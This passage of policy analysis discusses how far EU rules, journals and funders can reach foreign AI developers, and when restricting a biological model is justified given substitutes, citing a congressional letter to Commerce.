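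Some institutions can influence developers in other countries. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer general-purpose models there. An international journal can set the same terms for authors in every country, and a private funder can attach the same conditions to all its grants. None of these would stop a developer outside the EU who doesn't need European customers, a prestigious publication or such a grant.

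The objection is strongest for ordinary tools with many substitutes and weakest for a model that depends on rare experimental data or that only one group knows how to build. In their June letter, the members of Congress asked Commerce whether other public models, including open ones, had the ability that worried the department. Officials would need to answer the same question before restricting a biological tool, and again whenever a comparable model appeared elsewhere.
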